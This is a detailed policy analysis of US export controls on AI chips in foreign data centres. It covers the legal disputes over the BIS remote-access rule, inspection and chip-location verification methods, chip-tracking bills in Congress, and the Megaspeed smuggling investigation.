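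Lawyers object that BIS is reinterpreting a rule after the fact. National Law Review calls the reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise says companies from restricted countries had been able to rent capacity abroad.

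BIS's own record supports the objection. When it issued the 2023 control, it asked the public how it should deal with rented computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023), which suggests it did not think the control already covered rentals. BIS could reply that it was asking about ordinary cloud services with many customers, and that a site working mainly for one Chinese company was always a disguised purchase. That distinction is fair, but the 2023 control did not expressly mention remote users or a 50% threshold.

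BIS also did not correct the common reading in May 2026, when it issued guidance on this control. Two law firms' summaries of the guidance, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and Holland & Knight (2026), described the control as applying to chips destined for restricted-country companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also let existing operators keep using their chips only if their activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations. Under the 50% reading, an operator that mainly served a Chinese company might have failed that condition without knowing it.

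BIS would probably struggle to punish a company that relied in good faith on the common reading, because American courts can refuse to uphold a penalty when an agency gave no fair notice of what it forbade. The stricter reading would be more useful against a company that set up a data centre abroad for a Chinese buyer and hid the arrangement, since it could hardly claim it thought the deal was allowed.

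### Where the checks run out

Even an honest operator can have trouble finding out who uses its chips, because it often contracts with an intermediary, such as a reseller that rents 50 racks and lets them out to its own customers. BIS counts indirect access too, including access through a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted-country company. But an operator has no right to see a reseller's customer list unless its contract grants one, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies may have to amend contracts at several levels. The presumption about silence should speed up these amendments, because an operator that tolerates a secretive reseller may be unable to buy chips.

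Supplying models is the hardest case to count. Suppose a French AI company rents 10,000 chips and one in a hundred of its paying users is a business in China. It isn't clear how much of that compute the French company uses "for" the Chinese businesses, or how the operator would find out.

BIS expects checks to cover control as well as ownership, to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The licence requirement, however, depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up that moves from Beijing to Singapore, with its Chinese founders still in charge, would show up in the checks but might not count towards the 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight think BIS is stretching "ultimate parent" to include control, in which case the start-up would count.

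An operator could also cross the threshold without signing anything, for example if a Chinese group bought a Norwegian company that already rented ten racks from it. The operator would therefore need to check its customers' ownership regularly and have a contractual right to suspend a customer after a takeover.

A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting its rentals among operators. If a Chinese company rented three GB300 racks from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have about 117 million TPP, almost ten times the threshold, and every operator's records would be in order. BIS's provision on linked data centres would not apply, because the sites don't work as a single unit.

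That separation makes the compute less useful for training one large model, since the chips need to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for running finished models, because each site can answer its own share of users' requests. BIS can partly address this by notifying a company individually that it needs a licence for a particular buyer or destination, but it would first have to notice that ten operators had the same customer.

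Colocation landlords are less able than cloud companies to limit who uses the compute, because they may control the power and the locks but not the accounts on their tenants' machines. A seller that delivers to such a building can get the customer records from the tenant, which is usually the buyer. After delivery, the division of duties is less clear. WilmerHale read the rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which could include the landlord, although only the tenant knows when a new user pushes the total over the threshold. Landlords can protect themselves by requiring tenants to certify their users, but they would then depend on the tenants' honesty.

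BIS has left some important terms undefined. An existing data centre needs a licence by 17 February if it provides a "significant volume" of compute to restricted-country companies, but BIS has not quantified that volume. WilmerHale infer that BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold, and operators will probably use that figure. BIS was already asking the public in 2023 how to decide where a company has its headquarters, which matters more as more Chinese-founded companies move abroad.

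The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so if a licence is refused in Johor, a Chinese company could try to rent the same kind of chips in Virginia, subject to any sanctions or other laws that apply to it. There is a practical case for this gap, because American investigators and courts can easily reach an operator in Virginia. But they would first need a reason to look, and the rule does not require the operator to add up its Chinese customers' TPP.

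The gap could grow if American companies built more of their data centre capacity at home, because a larger share of the world's rentable chips would then be outside the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by the president about restricting these companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### Whether existing law covers a rented chip

BIS has strong grounds for regulating new sales, because it has long based licence requirements on what a buyer will do with the goods. Asking before chips ship what a data centre will do with them fits that practice.

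The legal question is harder for chips already in place. Treating everyone who rents a chip as its end user would mean that a cloud company abroad makes a transfer each time it signs up a customer, which seems to conflict with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. In the new rule, BIS therefore relies on a change in end use, which happens when the data centre starts to serve restricted-country companies above the threshold. A judge might question whether the use has changed if the owner was already renting out the chip.

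The question may not reach a judge soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions from the usual court review of agency rules, so a company would have to show that BIS had exceeded its legal powers, or raise the point in its defence when BIS tried to penalise it. Few operators will want to litigate, because winning would not oblige BIS to license their next order.

The rule's origins might give opponents another argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was split on whether to issue it. This does not make the rule unlawful, but the officials who judge licence applications must apply a text that other departments wrote.

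Where BIS already requires a licence, it can limit who rents the compute without deciding whether renting out a chip is an export, because the buyer accepts the conditions in return for the chips. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives the chips to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries lets BIS attach similar conditions there, at least for buyers without an American parent.

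Congress could settle the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to access through cloud services. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. Opponents of the rule may cite BIS's lobbying for the bill as evidence that it lacks this authority now. BIS can answer that it wanted Congress to confirm a power it already had, and American courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law.

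The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about the rule on 18 November. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new House. They would have reason to do so even if BIS prevailed in every dispute over chips abroad, because a power to control remote access itself could also cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

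## How a breach inside a foreign data centre would be found

An inspector who visits a data centre abroad has to establish whether the exported chips are still in the building, whether the operator has more chips than it is allowed, and who is using them. Most methods give good evidence on one of these questions and little or none on the others.

| Method | Are the chips still there? | Are there extra chips? | Who is using them? |
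| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit by inspectors | Yes, for the racks they check | Only in rooms they enter | No |
| Live video tour | Yes, less reliably | Only in rooms on camera | No |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Yes | No | No |
| Signal-delay check | Yes, while the chips are running and connected | No | No |
| Power readings | Roughly | Roughly | No |
| Operator's allocation and billing records | No | No | Yes, if the records are honest |

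### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its inspections end-use checks. Officials make a pre-licence check before goods ship to see whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification afterwards to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, of which only 54 were pre-licence checks.

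Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 11 such officers abroad in 2025, according to a congress.wiki (2025) summary of a bill that would post at least 20. With 11 officers, each would have made about 147 checks in the year, which allows about a day and a half of working time per check, including travel and paperwork.

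These totals cover every kind of controlled good, from firearms to chip-making tools, and the annual report gives no separate figure for data centres. The Commerce Department's inspector general audited checks in China and Hong Kong and found that officers verified less than 1% of the items exported there each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). Elsewhere, BIS sometimes relies on other US staff. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in a review of firearms exports that using staff without a dedicated role could make monitoring inconsistent.

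Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put funding for defence-related work, which includes end-use checks, at $239 million, about twice the 2024 amount. The administration has since requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) judges that even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources.

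An officer also needs the host government's consent. When Commerce Department agents checked Megaspeed's sites in 2025, they went with Singaporean law enforcement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. If a government holds up a check for 60 days, a policy adopted in October 2022 lets BIS put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The threat gives companies a reason to lobby their own governments to allow checks, but it can also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. According to the findings in the bill on officers, reproduced on congress.wiki, inconclusive checks can lead BIS to list a company wrongly.

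### Checking a sample of racks

An inspector with a day and a half cannot check every server on a large site, but a random sample can reveal missing ones. Suppose an operator has 500 racks on its books and has secretly sold 10 of them. The inspector checks 50 at random. The chance that all 10 missing racks fall outside the sample is (450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491), or about 35%, so the inspector has about a 65% chance of finding at least one missing rack.

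Inspectors would need to check about 130 racks to have a 95% chance of finding a gap. At ten minutes a rack, that would take about 22 hours, or three full days, which is twice as long as the average check allows. A second surprise visit with a fresh sample of 50 racks would do nearly as well, giving a combined 88% chance if the racks are still missing.

The chance of finding a gap by sampling racks depends mainly on the share of racks missing, and hardly at all on the size of the site. If an operator has sold 100 of its 5,000 racks, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of finding a gap. If it has sold only 10, the chance drops below 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch an operator that sells a substantial part of its stock, but it will probably miss small thefts from large sites.

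The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector chooses the racks and has a list to check them against. BIS's records show past shipments. Avellar and Grunewald note that the abolished data-centre programme required an inventory log, but BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not. In the UAE, where listed companies can import chips from Taiwan without telling BIS, an inspector might not even know the total number of chips to check for.

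Inspectors must also be able to recognise fakes. In a 2026 case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers for inspectors to count. If an inspector recognised only half the dummies, the 65% chance of detection would fall to about 40%. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check labels and serial numbers for signs of tampering. A stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity using the cryptographic key its manufacturer put inside it.

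Video inspection costs less than a visit. In one version, an auditor directs staff over a live link, telling them which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code so that they cannot play a recording. Software that generates fake video makes this less reliable than it once was. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and a data centre could install similar fixed cameras, each in view of at least one other.

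Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS call back chips at random. It would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a US embassy or consulate. An owner that had sold the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time. Data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre.

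The recalls are expected to add only a small fraction to these replacements, which is true if BIS asks for a handful of chips, but a strong test needs more. At 72 chips per rack, the 500-rack site would hold 36,000 chips. If 2% were missing, BIS would have to recall about 150 for a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The site would replace about 160 failed chips in a normal year, so the recalls would nearly double the work. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could tell a genuine chip from a replica.

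### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip's response time can also be evidence of its location. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message needs at least one millisecond to go 100 kilometres and back. A quick reply therefore limits how far away the chip can be.

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, and a trusted "landmark" server is in Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, which proves that this chip answered and that nobody prepared the answer in advance. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

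A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor behind a congested connection. The chip also takes time to sign the number, and each millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator could combine measurements from several landmark servers to narrow down the region where the chip must be, and suggests using other network data where users are close to a restricted country's border.

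*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this way of locating chips as highly feasible but "relatively low precision". PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, drawing on Reuters, compares the accuracy of Nvidia's version with locating a computer from its internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. Knowing the country is generally enough for export controls, but not for a licence that ties chips to one building, because a chip could be moved across town undetected.

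Developers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same study, give a similar figure for the software and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Their total is probably the better guide to the cost of a worldwide system. Both estimates are tiny compared with the value of the chips.

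The method has a large blind spot, because a chip can respond only when it is running and connected. Smugglers usually divert chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so many diverted chips never reach the data centre where a landmark server would check for them. The remedy is a registry of every exported chip and its intended location, so that a chip that never reported in would be flagged. Without a registry, nobody knows which chips should be responding.

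People can also deceive the system by tampering with delays or compromising a landmark server. Dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries make this harder. Deception also gets harder as the number of chips grows, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues in response to the claim that software checks can be fooled. Somebody hiding a large data centre would have to keep faking the locations of many thousands of chips at once.

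### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a fleet-monitoring tool in December 2025 and later released it as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers that reads each chip's power, temperature, utilisation and faults and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can monitor all its chips. The program is read-only, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can inspect what it collects. Once a day it can also check cryptographically that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings. Nvidia offers this check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100 and H200.

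The tool was optional at first, and Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was therefore unlikely to work against smuggling. Nvidia has since begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would also require the tool for all non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the software covered more than 100,000 chips and that its staff would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

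One hundred thousand chips is a start, but smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). It is also unclear what happens to a company that refuses or removes the software, since Nvidia has disclosed no penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

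The greater limitation is that the operator holds the evidence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, but Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. An operator that has sold 10 of its 500 racks could show BIS a flawless report on the other 490. To catch this, somebody has to compare the chips in the report with the chips that Nvidia and its distributors sold. Nvidia could do much of that from its own sales records, but it would need server makers and resellers to tell it where each machine ended up.

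### The tracking bills in Congress

Congress may soon require some form of tracking, mainly through the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed several methods, including regular on-site audits, certification by an American-headquartered company that kept control of the chips, and signal-delay checks.

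In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. This version did not require companies to add tracking technology or a remote shutdown function, and it let them count some existing security practices towards compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The commerce secretary would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a House amendment that would have begun with a study of which mechanisms were feasible and what they would cost.

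The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that the company did not comment. Nvidia's decision weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence largely settled the argument over feasibility, at least for its newest chips.

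The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence authorisation act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final version. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

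In its latest form the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. An operator can keep an inventory in a spreadsheet, whereas a signal-delay check of location does not rely on the operator's word alone. Commerce will decide how strict the requirement is when it writes the rule. Even the strict version would show only where a chip is. Foster plans to propose a tougher bill next year under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

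The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May 2026 but still needs a House vote. It would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects with their help, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer or accounts clerk who knows that a tenant is a front could provide evidence that no sensor would detect.

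### Finding chips that nobody declared

Having too many chips is a breach for an operator only where someone has set a numerical limit. BIS set limits in the 2025 licences for G42 and Humain but not in the UAE rule.

Where compute is capped, inspectors have to change how they sample. They can find missing racks by picking serial numbers from the operator's list and asking to see them, but to find undeclared racks they have to pick positions on the floor and check that the machines there are on the list. If an operator with 500 declared racks had hidden 10 more among them, a random check of 50 positions would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. An inspector who worked only from the list would find none of them, because every rack on it would be in place.

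Neither sample would detect extra chips in another building. The IAEA met the same problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities did not detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to judge a country's programme as a whole, using a wider range of information. For chips, the equivalent would include customs records, chip makers' sales data and the power supply of undeclared sites.

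Electricity use can help reveal undeclared chips because chips cannot run without power. At the ratio of about two kilowatts per chip that Soliman used for Abu Dhabi, 36,000 chips need roughly 72 megawatts. If a site declared that many chips but steadily drew 150 megawatts, its operator would need to explain the difference. But 10 hidden racks would add only about 1.4 megawatts, or 2%, and a hot week or a busy month could change the total by more than that. Electricity bills can therefore expose a large excess but not a small one, and they do not show whether the chips are American or Chinese.

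Signal-delay checks do not help find chips that an operator is hiding, because the operator would be unlikely to enrol them. If someone bought chips legally and then moved them, a registry would at least show that they were not where they should be.

### Who is using the chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November that the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Even a perfect count would give no information about the customers who logged in.

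The best evidence is in the operator's records of accounts, contracts, bills and which machines each customer was allocated. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud company works out how much computation each customer has used. The company multiplies the chip's peak speed by the share of that speed the customer used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. A customer that ran 100 H100s at half their 16-bit peak speed for 90 days would have used about 3.8 × 10²³ operations. The company would report these totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the billing records behind them.

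Such an audit would need changes to enforce the remote access rule, which came later and counts capacity instead of work done. A customer running 1,000 H100s for nine days would use the same 3.8 × 10²³ operations as one running 100 for 90 days, but 1,000 H100s exceed the 12 million TPP threshold and 100 are far below it. To find a breach, the auditor would have to check the allocation records, because the quarterly bill doesn't show the most chips that restricted-country customers could use at any one moment.

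These checks all depend on honest records, but an auditor can test the records against evidence that is harder to falsify, such as power readings. If the allocation log lists a rack as idle while its meter shows it drawing full power for weeks, somebody is running unrecorded work on it. The comparison needs a meter on each rack, because the power drawn by four racks out of 500 is too small to notice in the site's total.

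Payment records are another check, because the company paying the bill may not be the one on the contract. Network records show where a customer connects from and how much data moves, even when encryption hides the contents. They are weak evidence of nationality, though, because a Chinese company can connect through its Singapore office. A long training run may also send little data outside the building.

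Chip readings can also help show what kind of work a customer is doing without anyone reading its data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working in sync for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A service that answers users' questions tends to be busy during its users' day and quiet at night. Fleet Intelligence already collects utilisation, power and the condition of the links between chips, so an operator has much of the data needed to tell the two apart.

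Classifying the work would be most useful for checking the exemption for recommender systems, which depends on the type of work. An auditor could ask why a shopping company's "recommender" ran at full load for six weeks, like a training job. There might be an innocent explanation, because recommender systems need training too, and some of the newest ones resemble language models. Classification can show auditors where to ask questions, but it does not identify the customer. Customers who knew about the test could also change how they scheduled their work to evade it.

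No single operator's records can show that a customer has split its rentals among ten companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as American banks do to detect fraud. Banks have legal protection when they do so, and cloud companies would probably want the same protection before telling competitors about their customers.

### G42's assurance plan

The most ambitious proposal for watching users is G42's voluntary monitoring system. When G42 announced the system in February 2026, the company stated only an "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework for its American chips, according to Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg told a House committee that G42 would combine cryptographic tracking with end-user verification and build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials see whether anyone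 was misusing its clusters.

If it worked as he described, the plan would go further than Nvidia's tool, because it would link the chips to their users and let officials look without waiting for an audit.

G42 does not seem to have finished building the framework. The Emirati embassy mentions a pilot, but G42 and its partners were still exploring a shared system in March, and Avellar and Grunewald's paper, first published in August, describes the framework as "under development". No outside auditor appears to have published an assessment of it.

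Any assessment would have to start with the customer names. Cryptography can prove that a particular chip ran a particular job, but the customer's name comes from G42's own checks. If G42 recorded a reseller's name instead of the reseller's client, American officials would be misled about who was using the chips. An auditor would need access to contracts and payment records as well as the display, and the right to compare them with the power meters. Because the plan is voluntary, G42 could refuse to grant either.

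### Objections from industry and host countries

Critics object that any mechanism for checking a chip from outside gives attackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, which was used in only one commercial phone. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a set area).

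The reply is convincing about kill switches, but some of the worry remains, because any software that runs on every server and talks to an outside network can have flaws. Large operators already run a lot of monitoring software like this, though, and a program that can only read and report does less harm when it fails than one that can switch a chip off. The objection would apply in full to Foster's idea of a licence that each processor must verify.

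Privacy objections apply mostly to evidence about users, such as billing and allocation records. A signal-delay check carries no customer data because it only sends a number and measures a time. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an industry representative objected that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". He feared that reporting to Washington on the tasks that American chips run would increase foreign doubts about American technology, which some governments are already replacing. An independent auditor could reduce this concern by reading the records on site and telling BIS only whether the operator was over a threshold and by how much. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, though Avellar and Grunewald recommend one.

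Host governments may object to the location data too, since it would give a foreign state a live inventory of their computers. The Emirati armed forces, which are on the UAE rule's list, seem unlikely to send usage readings to an American company. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method, in which machines confirm only that neighbouring machines are still beside them. This would catch an operator that sold a few racks, but not one that moved the whole cluster.

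Nvidia's arrangement, in which the operator keeps the data and shows it when BIS asks, is probably easier for host governments to accept. But an operator with something to hide would have time to prepare. BIS could shorten that time by requiring an answer within hours or by asking at random intervals, but it would need staff to send the requests and read the replies.

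## What past breaches and penalties show

An inspection deters an operator only if failing it has consequences. The best-documented case so far is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia says it has counted. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and sanctioned it in November 2026. Neither US nor Singaporean prosecutors have charged the company, and it denies wrongdoing.

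### Megaspeed, from suspicion to sanction

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 自由財經's *黃仁勳旁謎樣女人 竟是晶片偷渡要角？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary then quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most of these products came from the American arm of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying China's military. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Bloomberg later reviewed trade records and put Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion.

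The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). That September, US officials visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. Three people told the New York Times that the officials were worried to find Nvidia products still in their boxes, because a buyer can show goods to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. The officials suspected that some chips were going to China but had no firm proof.

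The same sources said that the officials then took their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. But the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says the government first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025. Perhaps the earlier warning did not name Megaspeed, or never reached the police.

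| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens its investigation. |
| September 2024 | US officials visit the Malaysian data centres. |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation. |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS carries out a check in Singapore and interviews the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later takes over the criminal inquiry. |
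| February 2026 | Singapore closes its case against Alice Huang. A Malaysian landlord drops Megaspeed. |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. |

BIS acted 26 months after the visit to Malaysia and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling. The most damage occurred in the nine months between the visit and the end of sales, because the chips were still arriving. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026).

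Nvidia's refusal to sell was the quickest penalty in the case and probably the most effective. It came within about a month of the records request, and Nvidia did not need to meet any legal standard of proof. But the public did not learn of it for more than a year. In October 2025, four months after the refusal, Nvidia still said it had no evidence of smuggling and that Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud. It confirmed only that Megaspeed had placed no orders for some months and did not explain why. Other sellers therefore had no warning from Nvidia or BIS.

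The need for secrecy does not explain much of the delay in listing Megaspeed. A secret criminal inquiry can justify some delay, since a public listing tips off the suspects, but US agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Politics may explain more. BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly that Megaspeed was still missing from it. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, The Korea Times reported.

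BIS announced the listings, including Megaspeed's, on 23 November.

### What is alleged and what is established

The coverage contains two accusations. One is that chips were shipped from Malaysia to China, which would have broken US law at any time since 2022. The other is that the chips stayed in Malaysia and were used to do computing for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

There is more evidence for the second. Five people told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia hardware for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, the financing went through companies such as Megaspeed. Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer, and the company would use that commitment to raise money, buy the chips and pay a landlord to house them. YTL calls the claims speculative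 and says it provides only space, power, cooling and connections.

Corporate records support part of this account. Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment and other assets in June 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company in Singapore, and the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). An unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, and that such prepayments are common in the industry. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

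| Claim | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| Megaspeed's chips went on from Malaysia to China | US and Singaporean investigators suspect it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. |
| Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor for Alibaba | The New York Times reports it from five sources. YTL disputes the report. |
| Speedmatrix pledged equipment to an Alibaba company | Malaysian corporate records show it. |
| Alice Huang misled Singapore's police about her role | The police concluded that she did and warned her. There was no trial. |
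| The seven companies pose a risk of diversion | BIS decided this when it listed them. |

Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes BIS's reason for its decision as the "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without showing that any chips were diverted, so the decision is weaker than it sounds.

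The law is clearest on sending chips to China, but nobody has published proof that any arrived. The rental to Alibaba is better supported, but no rule expressly covered it until the remote access rule of November 2026, and BIS's broader reading of its 2023 control is open to challenge. Punishing a breach takes both a clear rule and good evidence, and the government may not have had both for either accusation.

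### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police looked for breaches of Singapore law, mainly false declarations about who was buying the servers and where they were going. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. To prove a false declaration, the police had to find out whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, and the records were abroad.

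Supermicro, a Californian maker of servers with Nvidia chips, was one holder of those records. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes the company's cooperation as limited. Singapore also asked US officials for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but says it has received little. The police held Alice Huang's passport for eight months. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to establish an offence, gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information, returned the passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

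A source told CBS News, in *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026), that Singaporean investigators suspect "some or all" of the servers went to China. If so, both governments wanted to know where the servers had gone, and Singapore had the chief executive in its territory for eight months while evidence it needed was in the United States. Neither government has publicly explained why they could not bring the evidence and the executive together. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since said that Singapore is working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Business Times' *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

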